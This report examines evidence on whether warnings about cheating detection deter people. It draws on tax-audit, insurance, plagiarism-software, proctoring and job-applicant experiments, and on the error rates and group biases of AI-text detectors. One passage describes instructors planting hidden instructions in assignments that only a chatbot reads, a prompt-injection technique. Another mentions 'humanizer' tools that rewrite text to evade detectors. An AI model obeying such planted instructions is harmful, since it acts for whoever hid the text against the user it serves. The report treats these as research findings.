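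Both surveys also found that people overestimate the risk without anyone lying to them. Uruguayan owners guessed more than three times the true rate, and Bulgarian owners nearly eight times. This overestimation may help an institution that says nothing. Lang and Wambach's ambiguity model gives a different reason for saying nothing, since it assumes that people guess correctly on average. But the Bulgarian results give no sign that saying nothing works better than being candid. Firms given no figure reported about 1% more in wages than firms given a figure of 1% or 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. That margin is several percentage points wide, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage.

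If the Bulgarian researchers are right, a higher stated chance of an audit can deter more, and an agency willing to lie could save money. Each audit cost about $500, so carrying out the 60% threat cost about $300 per firm. Threatening 60% but auditing only 1% would have saved $295 of that. But the agency kept its word and still came out ahead. After audit costs, the 60% messages brought in about $764 per firm over ten months, compared with $343 for the 1% messages.

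Neither tax authority lied, so neither experiment can show whether a false figure would keep deterring firms over time. At first, a false 60% should work as well as a true one, because a firm reading the message can't tell them apart. After a few months, firms can ask each other whether they have been inspected. In Bulgaria, inspectors had visited about 60% of the firms given that figure, which may be part of why the effect lasted. Even with a firm's own audit removed from the data, what it heard about other firms' audits could still affect its behavior.

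An announcement may also change beliefs less than the person making it hopes. In Uruguay, each extra percentage point in the letter's stated chance raised an owner's own estimate nine months later by about 0.4 points, though that figure is uncertain. Owners who had read a figure of around 12% still estimated the chance at around 35%. Existing beliefs could limit the effect of an exaggerated figure in the same way.

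The chance of an audit also differs from the reliability of a detector. Suppose students know that their university checks 30% of essays, and they believe its detector catches 80% of AI-written ones. They would then put the chance of an AI-written essay being flagged at 24%. If the university persuades them that the detector catches 98%, their estimate rises only to about 29%, a much smaller change than the jump from 25% to 50% that had no reliable effect in Uruguay. A claim about accuracy would raise the estimate a lot only if students had thought the detector was poor and knew that the university checked most essays. A false accuracy figure can also count as evidence against a flagged student, whereas a false audit rate can't count against an honest business owner because the inspector still has to find something wrong in the invoices.

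Even a truthful threat can backfire when most of the people who receive it are honest. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses, in which enforcement messages raised compliance outside the big cities but had the opposite effect on already compliant firms near city tax offices. When a university sends a stern warning to every student, most of the recipients likewise had no plan to cheat.

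### A warning letter for insurance claims

Insurers have run less precise tests of the same idea. Blais and Bacher (2007), in *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*, studied people who exaggerate what a burglar took. Over six months, four Quebec insurers gave a warning letter to randomly chosen people claiming for a theft at home and handled the other claims as usual. In the letter, the insurers said they would prosecute anyone who exaggerated a claim, reminded claimants of the penalties, and added that society considers exaggerating a claim dishonest. The form these claimants had to sign included a summary of the letter.

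The study covered 765 claims. According to CrimeSolutions' *Deterrent-Letter Project*, a summary on a US Department of Justice website, people who got the letter claimed an average of 5.16% of the value of their insurable goods, compared with 5.81% for the others. This was about $2,470 instead of $2,781, or 11% less, a statistically significant difference. In another experiment by the same researchers, Bâcher and Blais, the control group also tended to claim more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

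This is better evidence of deterrence than the British figures on voice analysis, because the insurers chose at random who got the warning and changed nothing else. It supports using a plain threat of prosecution with no claim about technology. But the letter didn't state the chance of being caught, so the trial can't show whether a higher stated chance would have reduced padding further. The letter also combined a threat with a moral appeal, and the Bulgarian results suggest that a moral appeal can work without a threat.

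As with the withdrawn claims in Britain, some of the saving may have come from honest people, such as a nervous claimant who left a stolen camera off the list because they had no receipt. The insurers could have estimated how much of it did by interviewing a random sample from both groups about what they had lost and what they had left out of their claims.

### An experiment that would settle the question

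A university could measure the extra deterrence from exaggeration without lying to anyone, by making different claims true in different courses. It would randomly assign courses to have either 10% or 60% of their essays checked. Separately, it would assign each of these courses a detector that catches either half or nine-tenths of AI-written essays, with the same false positive rate. It would tell students the true figures for their course. In other courses, it would say only that it uses a detector, and in the rest it would say nothing.

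If students cheated equally often wherever the university mentioned a detector, the deterrence would come from the mention itself. If they cheated less as the share of essays checked rose, but did not respond to the detector's stated sensitivity, the university would gain nothing by exaggerating its accuracy. If a higher stated sensitivity did reduce cheating, the reduction would be roughly the most that a false claim could achieve while students still believed it.

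The university couldn't measure cheating by counting flags, because the better detector would flag more essays even if students cheated just as much. Staff would need to question a random sample of students from every course about their essays, without knowing what the university had told those students. They would misjudge some students, but the university could still compare the courses if staff made similar mistakes in each. The university should also assign messages by course instead of by student, because classmates talk and could learn of the other versions, as the Bulgarian accountants did when they received several.

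The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of students cheat and an announcement cuts that to 16%. The university would need about 1,450 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it could assign students individually and judge every case correctly. It would need about 5,000 in each group to distinguish that announcement from a stronger one that cuts cheating to 14%, so several universities would probably have to take part. A benefit agency could reach those numbers more easily, and one has already run a partly similar trial. Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, in *Catch me if you can*, randomly assigned people claiming unemployment benefits from a US state to messages meant to encourage honesty, while a machine-learning program estimated each person's risk of fraud.

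Measuring the harm to honest people would take a second, cheaper experiment. Researchers could give members of disciplinary panels the same set of invented case files, each with a flag, a denial and some drafts, so no real student would have to be accused. Half the panels would read that the detector is "98% accurate", and the other half would read its sensitivity and false positive rate. The difference in how often they found against the innocent students in the files would show how much the exaggeration harms a student who is wrongly flagged.

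## Whether warnings about detectors deter students and job applicants

Long before chatbots, teachers ran simpler versions of that experiment in their own classes with plagiarism software, which looks for passages that an essay shares with web pages, articles or other students' work. Unlike an AI-text detector, plagiarism software can show the copied source, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how students respond to AI detectors.

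### Warnings about plagiarism software

The American political scientists Braumoeller and Gaines (2001) found that stern warnings had no effect on plagiarism, but telling students that software would check their papers reduced it a great deal. The deterrence rule would predict this, because a student who thinks nobody can check has little reason to fear even a harsh penalty.

By contrast, warning students about Turnitin had no effect on plagiarism in an experiment at California State University, Northridge. Youmans (2011) describes the experiment in *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?* and had expected students who knew about the software to plagiarise less. The professor told a randomly chosen half of the students in two classes that Turnitin would scan their term papers. But Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not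 deter cheating, study finds* (2012) reports that all 90 students had already learned how Turnitin worked and signed contracts promising not to cheat, so the warned half learned only that the professor would use the software this time.

The experiment was also small, with 45 students in each half. About 31% of the papers contained at least 10% unoriginal writing, and a sample of that size had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a fall from 31% to 8%.

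In this experiment and a second one with 37 students, four students clearly broke the plagiarism rules, and all four had been in groups warned about the software. Youmans suggested that such students either doubted that Turnitin would catch them or were desperate. A more confident claim about the software might deter only the students who doubted it. One of the four admitted to copying because time had run out. The other three said they didn't know how to use other people's work fairly, though students who are caught have a reason to say this.

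In *Rational Ignorance in Education*, Dee and Jacob (2010) attribute plagiarism mainly to students' ignorance. The two economists recruited 28 courses at a selective American college and paired similar ones, often two taught by the same professor. In one randomly chosen course from each pair, students had to complete an online tutorial before they could upload their papers. The tutorial showed right and wrong ways to use a source and ended with a nine-question quiz. None of the 573 students knew they were in a study.

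The economists ran about 1,250 papers through Turnitin and read the suspicious ones themselves, because the software often flagged properly quoted text. Even among the papers with the highest scores, about half contained no plagiarism. They found plagiarism in 3.3% of papers from the ordinary courses and 1.3% of those from the tutorial courses, according to *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. That is a fall of about two thirds, although one of Dee and Jacob's more cautious estimates is 41%.

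The tutorial doesn't seem to have worked by frightening students. In a survey a month after the semester ended, nearly all the students from the tutorial courses answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others. Students from the tutorial courses were not significantly more likely to think that a professor would notice plagiarism, act on it or report it. Only 51% of students answered the survey, so it could have missed some increase in fear. But nearly all the plagiarism consisted of sentences and phrases copied without attribution, an easy mistake for students who don't know the rules. The tutorial also helped most among students with lower SAT scores, who plagiarized most often.

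### Catching people, and other warnings

Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, tested a detector whose findings were hard for students to dispute. In 2019 they gave students in finance, management and accounting classes Excel software with an identifying code for each student, which showed when homework had been copied from a classmate's file. Their randomised trial found that telling students the software could detect copying had little effect, but telling students that they had been caught and were now on a watch list cut later attempts to cheat by at least 65%.

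Georgia Tech's *In Online Courses, Catching Cheaters May be More Effective Than Warning Them* reports that even emails sent a week before an assignment was due didn't deter cheating, though the researchers couldn't confirm that students had read the first warning. The detection code also missed anyone who got answers from outside the class, so some of those caught may have switched to outside sources. In finance and management, cheating was 80 to 90% lower in later semesters. Dench thinks the culture had changed, but the drop wasn't measured against a randomly chosen comparison group.

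This result counts against exaggerating a detector's accuracy to deter cheats. The researchers' claim about their detector was true and about as strong as such a claim can be, yet it did little until students saw the detector work. A university with a weak AI detector can't easily give students that proof, and an honest student who receives the same email learns that the detector makes mistakes.

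Some warnings reduce cheating even if no one has been caught first. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, tested a stern warning before an online exam in a course with 409 students. The warning significantly reduced cheating, while an honour code had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Alm, Button and colleagues (2026), in *Do academic honesty statements work?*, found no significant difference in exam results when they randomly assigned students to read and acknowledge an honesty statement.

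The evidence on the exam warning is strong because the researchers measured cheating directly. A related study by the same team, *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues), covered two exams taken by 632 students in India. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the methods, which was to plant a fake web page that search engines would show to anyone who searched for a question's exact wording.

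In *Technology and Plagiarism in the University*, Johnson, Patton and colleagues (2003) describe a course at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which the professor told students to expect a search for papers that shared text but didn't tell them how it would work. They compared this to police announcing extra speed checks over a holiday weekend without saying where the radar traps are. They also left one of the software's settings out of their published report so that students couldn't learn it.

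The software compared all 590 papers with one another and found two cases of copying, involving five students. Johnson and colleagues took this as support for their approach. But every student had received the same warning, so nobody knows how many would have copied without it. In earlier years, a much cruder check usually found about one case.

### What could reconcile the experiments

A warning about detection can change behaviour only if it changes what people believe. Students in 2001 may not have known that software could search thousands of documents for a copied sentence. Youmans's students had all heard how Turnitin worked before half of them got the warning. A warning may therefore deter people much more when the technology is new to them than when it is routine.

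People also have to notice the warning and think it applies to them. The students in India read theirs just before starting the exam, and Dee and Jacob's students couldn't upload a paper until they had dealt with the tutorial. A paragraph in a course handbook is easier to miss. A student who doesn't realise that copying a sentence counts as plagiarism has no reason to worry about plagiarism detectors.

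This last point probably matters even more with AI, because one course may allow students to use a chatbot to correct their grammar while another forbids it. Students could learn which rule applies from a short tutorial, but not from a threat about detection, and the tutorial wouldn't harm honest students.

Before-and-after comparisons are more favourable to announcing software, but they can't separate these explanations. Dee and Jacob report that the share of Croatian medical students' papers with more than 10% of their text matching a source fell from 66% to 11% after the school warned students about penalties and told them it would use software. The school did both at once, and the comparison was between students from different years. Tabach (2026) reports in *Can Humans Detect AI?* that plagiarism at the University of Botswana fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after students heard about Turnitin.

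### Exam scores under a webcam

The Twente researchers cited studies in which scores fell after universities introduced webcam proctoring. Alessio and colleagues found one of the larger falls, in an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. The course's nine sections drew questions from the same pool. Four sections used webcam proctoring for at least one of the four tests, and students didn't know in advance which tests would be proctored.

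| Test conditions | Average score | Share of allotted time used |
|---|---|---|
| No proctoring | 89.4% | 41.2% |
| Locked browser, no video | 93.2% | 40.0% |
| Webcam recording | 74.3% | 20.4% |

After adjusting for the difficulty and length of the tests, the researchers estimated that webcam proctoring lowered scores by 17 points. Proctored students also finished in about half the time, as one would expect if students had previously been looking things up. Locking the browser didn't lower scores, perhaps because students could still use a book or a phone, but only 20 students in one section took tests with a locked browser.

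Instructors chose whether to proctor their tests, so the sections may have differed in other ways. Alessio and colleagues also cite three earlier studies that found no difference between results on supervised and unsupervised tests. The effect of proctoring probably depends on how much students were cheating before, and the course in Ohio may have been easy to cheat in.

A fall in the average score doesn't show how many people had been cheating. If half the students had cheated and each lost 34 points when they had to stop, the average would fall by 17 points. It would also fall by 17 points if nobody had cheated but nervousness about the webcam lowered everyone's score by that much. The shorter test times fit the first explanation better, but nervous students may also hurry.

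According to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, students in a recent Brown University course taught by a professor named Serrano averaged 96 on the midterm, while those who sat the in-person final averaged 48. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. Of these 27, 22 had scored a perfect 100 on the midterm. A harder final could explain the lower average, but students with perfect scores rarely have reason to abandon a course. Serrano estimates that at least 50 students cheated on the midterm. An ordinary supervised exam exposed the problem, without any detector.

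Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who took all their exams under Proctorio. Most said it made them more anxious, but the researchers found that worrying about a wrong flag did not directly lower scores. Students who responded averaged 218 of the course's 255 points, compared with 194 for those who didn't, so the survey may have missed many of the students who struggled most. Because every student was proctored, the study also couldn't show how they would have done without a webcam.

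An earlier study by the same researchers compared 44 students who took a final exam under webcam proctoring with 587 who took it in a testing centre with human supervisors. Anxiety was more closely linked to poor results in the webcam group, mostly among very anxious students. The students chose where to take the exam, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But if the effect is real, webcam proctoring lowers some honest students' marks even when it flags nobody.

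A university could measure how being watched affects honest students' scores by letting everyone use notes and the internet in a practice exam and randomly assigning half of them to a webcam. Students would have few ways left to cheat, so most of any difference in scores would come from being watched.

### Warnings about AI detectors

Some instructors already use AI detection to frighten students. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of online forum posts, found instructors telling students how a hidden instruction could expose them. The instructor adds text to an assignment that students don't notice but a chatbot reads, such as an order to mention an unusual word. The threat is credible because the instructor can demonstrate it in class, but students who see the demonstration also learn what to look for.

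Tabach tested a warning in a small experiment in which 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve read that an "AI detection tool" would analyse their submission and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine read no such warning. Most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot reply, the median was 0.953 with the warning and 0.978 without it.

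The writers who read the warning spent nearly two minutes longer on each piece, and judges asked to pick the "human" text from a pair chose theirs 54% of the time. This might mean that a warning makes people disguise their use of AI instead of giving it up. But the statistical test treated nearly 2,000 judgements as independent, although they concerned only 41 pieces of writing. One of the warned writers had never used the chatbot, and without that person's two pieces the figure was about 52%. The writers were also allowed to use AI and faced no penalty for a high score, so the experiment is weak evidence of how students who could fail a course would respond.

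Asking people not to use AI, without any threat, may reduce its use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people recruited through the website Prolific to answer a survey about drones. They suspected 4 of 50 people of using AI in the ordinary version. In another version, they asked participants not to use AI, explaining that they wanted the opinions of real people, and suspected none of the 50. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

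On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small paid tasks, the same researchers suspected 84% of participants of using AI. Everyone on both sites had agreed to a consent form saying the researchers would record what they typed and where they clicked. So even an accurate notice of close monitoring did not stop most people on Mechanical Turk. They may not have read it, or they may have correctly expected to be paid anyway.

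Who people think will read their work may matter more than warnings about detectors. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that people used ChatGPT less when a human would assess what they wrote. The experiment concerned who judges the work, not who looks for cheating, but it raises the possibility that a university would deter more people by saying that a teacher will read every essay than by boasting about its software.

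Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered a trial in January with about 450 people. Some would be told that they could use AI for a short writing task, some that they must not, and the rest would be told nothing about AI use. Participants don't hear about a detector, so the trial tests the effect of a rule rather than a detector warning.

None of these trials varied what people were told about an AI detector's reliability, so they can't show whether saying "98% accurate" deters more cheating than saying "we use a detector". The case for overstating accuracy depends on that comparison.

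### Warning job applicants not to fake

Employers have warned applicants about detection for much longer. A personality test might ask how far an applicant agrees with "I always finish what I start", and most applicants can guess which answer the employer wants. Some tests therefore include statements that almost nobody could honestly agree with, such as "I have never told a lie", to identify people who are trying to look good. These statements can't reliably distinguish liars from unusually scrupulous people, so a warning that the test can identify faked answers may overstate what it can do.

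Dwight and Donovan (2003) combined earlier experiments on such warnings in *Do Warnings Not to Fake Reduce Faking?* On average, warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect equal to 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their own experiment suggested that a warning works best when it says both that the employer can identify faking and what will happen to those who do it. As with the Quebec insurers' letter, much of the effect may come from the stated consequence.

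As with exam scores, a lower average doesn't prove that only the dishonest changed their behaviour. Suppose 30% of applicants fake, and faking raises each of their scores by 8 points. The average could fall by 2.3 points in several ways:

| Who lowers their answers after the warning | Change in their scores | Fakers' remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakers | −7.7 points | 0.3 points |
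| Everyone equally | −2.3 points | 8 points |
| Only honest applicants | −3.3 points | 11.3 points |

In the first case, the warning works almost perfectly. In the last, it makes the test less fair, because conscientious people who fear looking too good play down their real strengths while the fakers keep faking. All three cases would contribute the same 0.23 to an average across experiments. To tell them apart, researchers need another measure of what applicants are like, such as a test they took earlier when no job was at stake.

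### Catching AI help in remote tests

An employer who gives applicants a written test online has much the same problem as Xu and Malkin had with their survey. The researchers looked mainly for pasted answers. Evidence of pasting is easier to explain to an accused applicant than a judgement about style, but they never learned for certain who had used AI, so they couldn't calculate how many AI users they missed or how many honest people they wrongly suspected. An employer who copied their method would have no error rates to quote to applicants. A check for pasting would also miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in.

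Blocking copy and paste didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, while 29.4% gave useless or irrelevant answers. About one in seven left no keystroke record, which suggests they had tampered with the monitoring code. The researchers propose screen recording as a last resort, though they admit people could get around that too.

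Applicants can also have an AI agent take the whole test in their web browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to three of these agents. Claude's agent left no record of pasting or normal typing, so software that checked only for pasted text would have missed it, but software that checked for missing keystrokes could have caught it. When they asked for answers written without AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts. Gemini refused every version of the survey, and Perplexity completed the no-AI version in only 7 of 30 attempts. An employer can make the same request on the first page of a test without claiming anything about detection.

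## How many honest people are flagged, and who they are

Flagging applicants for AI use can harm honest ones, whereas asking them not to use AI does not. How many honest applicants are harmed depends first on the false positive rate. The best commercial detectors now very rarely flag long, unedited prose written before ChatGPT.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. They also had four language models imitate each passage, to measure how often the detectors caught AI text. With a flagging threshold of 0.5 on the detectors' 0-to-1 scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the AI passages. The free detector, trained on text from the old GPT-2 model,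 flagged 95% of the human passages.

About half of the human passages came from old novels and the rest from news stories, blogs, reviews and résumés, with none from students. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used writing closer to what a university would check: nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five short essays. In the three years before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a similar check on 200 older texts.

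| Test | Human writing tested | Pangram's wrong flags | GPTZero's wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants with five essays each | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0% | 0% |

A detector that flags none of n honest texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/n. This upper limit is 0.15% for the Chicago passages, 1% for the abstracts and 1.5% for the 200 mixed texts. Even at 0.15%, a detector would wrongly flag 150 of every 100,000 honest essays.

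The results for these two products don't necessarily apply to other detectors. *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that a review of 90 studies, published in *Discover Education* on 17 October 2026, found that results varied considerably between detectors. A university could therefore learn little about the one product it has bought from an average over all 90 studies. The article also describes a February 2026 test on 192 texts, in which Originality classified 69% correctly and Turnitin 61%. Both were least accurate on texts that mixed human and AI writing. These accuracy figures are far from the Chicago results, though they don't show how many of the mistakes were wrong flags.

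### Why the results differ

Short texts give a detector less evidence, so a forum post or a short exam answer is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a long essay. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero flagged about 3% of human-written product and restaurant reviews under 50 words, and Pangram flagged about 2%.

The threshold for flagging an essay matters at least as much. GPTZero labels each text "human", "mixed" or "AI written" and gives a confidence level. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it AI-written with high confidence. When they also counted mixed texts and less confident labels, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. An instructor who treats "mixed" as a flag will therefore wrongly flag many more essays than the table suggests.

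Two tests of GLTR, a free detector from 2019, gave very different results. University of Maryland researchers found that it wrongly flagged human writing about 7% of the time, the ABA Journal reports. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran it with its standard settings on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged 99.9% of them. The tests used different texts and settings, and either difference could explain the gap.

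The effect of genre is harder to judge, because recent writing may contain AI text. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but 27% of theology abstracts. They link high scores to the long words and academic vocabulary common outside the sciences. Yet Pangram flagged none of the 152 abstracts in theology and political science from a decade earlier. Unless scholars in those fields have changed how they write, it is more likely that many of them now use AI.

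A more basic difficulty is that flagging AI-edited writing is a mistake only if the course allows such editing. Karr and colleagues asked a chatbot to improve the prose of these same older abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The chatbot was free to do more than correct grammar, so the changes weren't trivial, but the ideas and the first draft were the scholars' own. A vendor cannot know each course's rules, so it cannot say how often its software will flag students who have obeyed them.

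The same researchers ran all the chatbot's versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. Each detector then flagged fewer than 4% of them. A student who lets a chatbot polish a paragraph may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who hands in an essay written entirely by a chatbot and pays to disguise it. The result may not hold for every humanizer. When Jabarian and Imas tried another, StealthGPT, the detector Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts.

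The University of Kentucky's teaching centre warns that detectors' performance can also shift in less than a semester, as companies update the detectors and the chatbots. In 2024, Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* put Originality's false positive rate at 9.2%, while the Chicago figure a year later was about 0.1%. The two tests also used different texts, and the first came from Pangram, a competitor of Originality.

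How a file is prepared can also change whether a detector labels it as AI. Before their main analysis, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from the application files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An instructor who uploads a student's document as it is skips this step.

### Writers who learned English late, and disabled writers

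The best-known evidence that AI detectors wrongly flag some groups more than others is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

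The cause seemed to be vocabulary. Many detectors of the time measured how predictable each word was, and people writing carefully in a second language tend to choose common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of this explanation. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT reworded them to sound more native, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. An honest student could therefore have lowered their risk of being flagged by having ChatGPT reword their essay.

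According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The newer tests suggest that some vendors have largely fixed the problem. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had submitted English test scores. The detectors flagged so few of the older essays that the study could have missed a moderate gap, but not one as large as the 2023 gap. These applicants also wrote well enough to try for a competitive American programme, and not all international students write that well.

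Park and colleagues tested 13 free detectors, most of them built by researchers, on a much larger collection. A commercial editing service, where one of the study's three researchers works, supplied 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and as corrected by a human editor. On originals from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for another. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so correcting a writer's English can make a false flag more or less likely, depending on the detector. The study had no native writers for comparison, but the Binoculars result shows that a detector can avoid mistaking second-language English for AI writing.

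A university should still not assume that its own detector is equally accurate for every group. The detector may be older, or used with a looser threshold or on shorter texts. Even when error rates are equal, one group can come under more suspicion than another. In the latest admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. A reader who learns those figures may begin to doubt every international applicant, including those who wrote their essays themselves.

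There is less evidence about disabled students. Keith Altman, the lawyer for accused students, told the ABA Journal that detectors flag many autistic students because their teachers have taught them to write plainly and directly. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the evidence that detectors and people mistake autistic writing for AI as anecdotal. Precise percentages circulate online, but GradPilot, a company, warns in its marketing blog post *AI Detectors Flag Autistic and ADHD Writers* that it couldn't trace them to any real study. A university could test this by running its detector on supervised exam essays from students registered with its disability office who agree to it. Until someone does, a university can't support a claim that its detector is biased against autistic students or that it treats everyone equally.

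### Washington State's memo

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026, and one reason it gave was that the detector's errors fell unequally. The memo put the number of wrong flags in one term at almost 1,485 out of 148,547 assessments. This estimate assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, which Davis called disputed. He attributed a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, but Token Runner points out that this is the memo's reading and that Turnitin had claimed less than 1% for whole documents. If AI wrote a fifth of the assessments and the true rate was 0.5%, the detector would have flagged about 590 honest ones.

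The memo also reports that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the instructor had offered the detector's output and no other evidence. The boards decided that a flag alone proved too little, so the figure doesn't show how many of the accused were innocent. Some of the students in these cases may have cheated, and some in the other two thirds may not have.

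The figure is better evidence about instructors than about software. The university already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone, as a faculty member pointed out in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. Some did anyway, and those cases made up a third of the boards' AI cases. The rule protected those students from a finding against them, but they still had to go through a hearing.

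The faculty member thought the rule was a reason to keep the flags, since the university had already banned their misuse and some instructors used them well, as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The post also asked how the university had measured the "distress and anger" that the memo reported among students. The senate replied that Davis had pointed to complaints from students who felt unfairly accused. Those complaints show that the harm exists but not how common it is. Davis's other objection would remain even with better software, because Turnitin shows its AI score to the instructor and not to the student, who can't explain a problem before someone else has noticed it.

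### What successful deterrence does to a flag

Washington State's estimate depends on how many students write their own work, as does the chance that a flagged essay involved cheating. If a warning about detection works, more students will write their own work. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, suppose the warning cuts cheating from 20% of essays to 2%. The last column repeats the calculation with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

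| Essays AI wrote | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Same share with a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 8 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 40 | 9.5 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 16 | 9.8 | 38% | 5.8% |

The software is the same in every row. Deterrence removes guilty students from the flagged group, but the innocent ones remain, and the software flags one or two more because it has more honest essays to misjudge.

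A claim that the university wrote when cheating was common can therefore become false as cheating becomes less common. "When our software flags an essay, it is right 95% of the time" is true in the first row of the table. In the last row, the software is right only 62% of the time, and a panel that still believes the old figure will find against many innocent students. Overall accuracy, however, rises from 95.2% to 98.6%, because the detector correctly passes more honest essays. The university could truthfully announce that its detector had become more accurate even though its flags had become much less reliable.

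The more cheating an exaggerated claim deters, the less accurate it becomes about flagged students, because a larger share of them are honest. A published false positive rate of 1% describes only honest essays, so it stays the same however many students cheat, as long as the detector, its threshold and the way honest students write don't change.

A fall in cheating from 20% to 2% is larger than any warning has produced in the experiments. A fall of two thirds, about what the plagiarism tutorial and the watch list produced, would leave 53 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, or 15% wrong. But students who keep cheating after a warning are likely to be those who know how to hide it. If the detector caught only 40% of the cheating in the last row, it would flag 8 essays correctly and about 10 wrongly.

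Cheating seems to be becoming more common. In 2023, Turnitin found that 3.5% of submissions were at least 80% AI-written, according to Campus Technology. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the share above 80% was 19.4% at American institutions and about half that in Britain and Australia. Do cites a survey in which the share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those shares applied to essays, 29% of the flags from the detector in the example would have been wrong in 2024 and about 8% in 2026. A flag is probably stronger evidence than it was two years ago in a typical course, but not in one where a warning has worked or where students have little reason to cheat.

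### Good tools, fallible teachers and millions of documents

Defenders of detectors can point to the table's last column, where the false positive rate is 0.1% and about 94% of flags are correct even when the deterrent is very successful. Jabarian and Imas found rates close to that for two products, and Jabarian said in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, that the leading detectors were "working super well".

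Defenders of AI detectors can also argue that teachers do worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. The officers did better than chance, but their ratings imply that they leaned towards "AI" for about a third of the human essays. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that people who use chatbots a lot are much better at this. But Davis reports that even these experts can wrongly suspect 4% or more of human texts, and Fortune (2025) notes that few people have the skill. A university that switches off a good detector and tells its teachers to trust their instincts may accuse more innocent students.

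The tests that found almost no errors are good evidence that some detectors work, but they mainly concern Pangram, while the universities in this debate mostly bought Turnitin. They don't show that a flag from a different product deserves the same trust. A dean who read about the Chicago study and announced that "AI detection is now over 99% accurate" would be overstating the evidence if the campus used another detector.

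Even a low false positive rate can also affect many people when a detector is widely used. Turnitin's detector checked 38 million submissions in its first six weeks. If people wrote 90% of that many submissions, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 342,000 wrong flags, a rate of 0.1% about 34,000, and a rate of 0.01% about 3,400. A teacher with poor judgement can misjudge only their own students, who will have other teachers next term, but the same software may check a student's work in every course.

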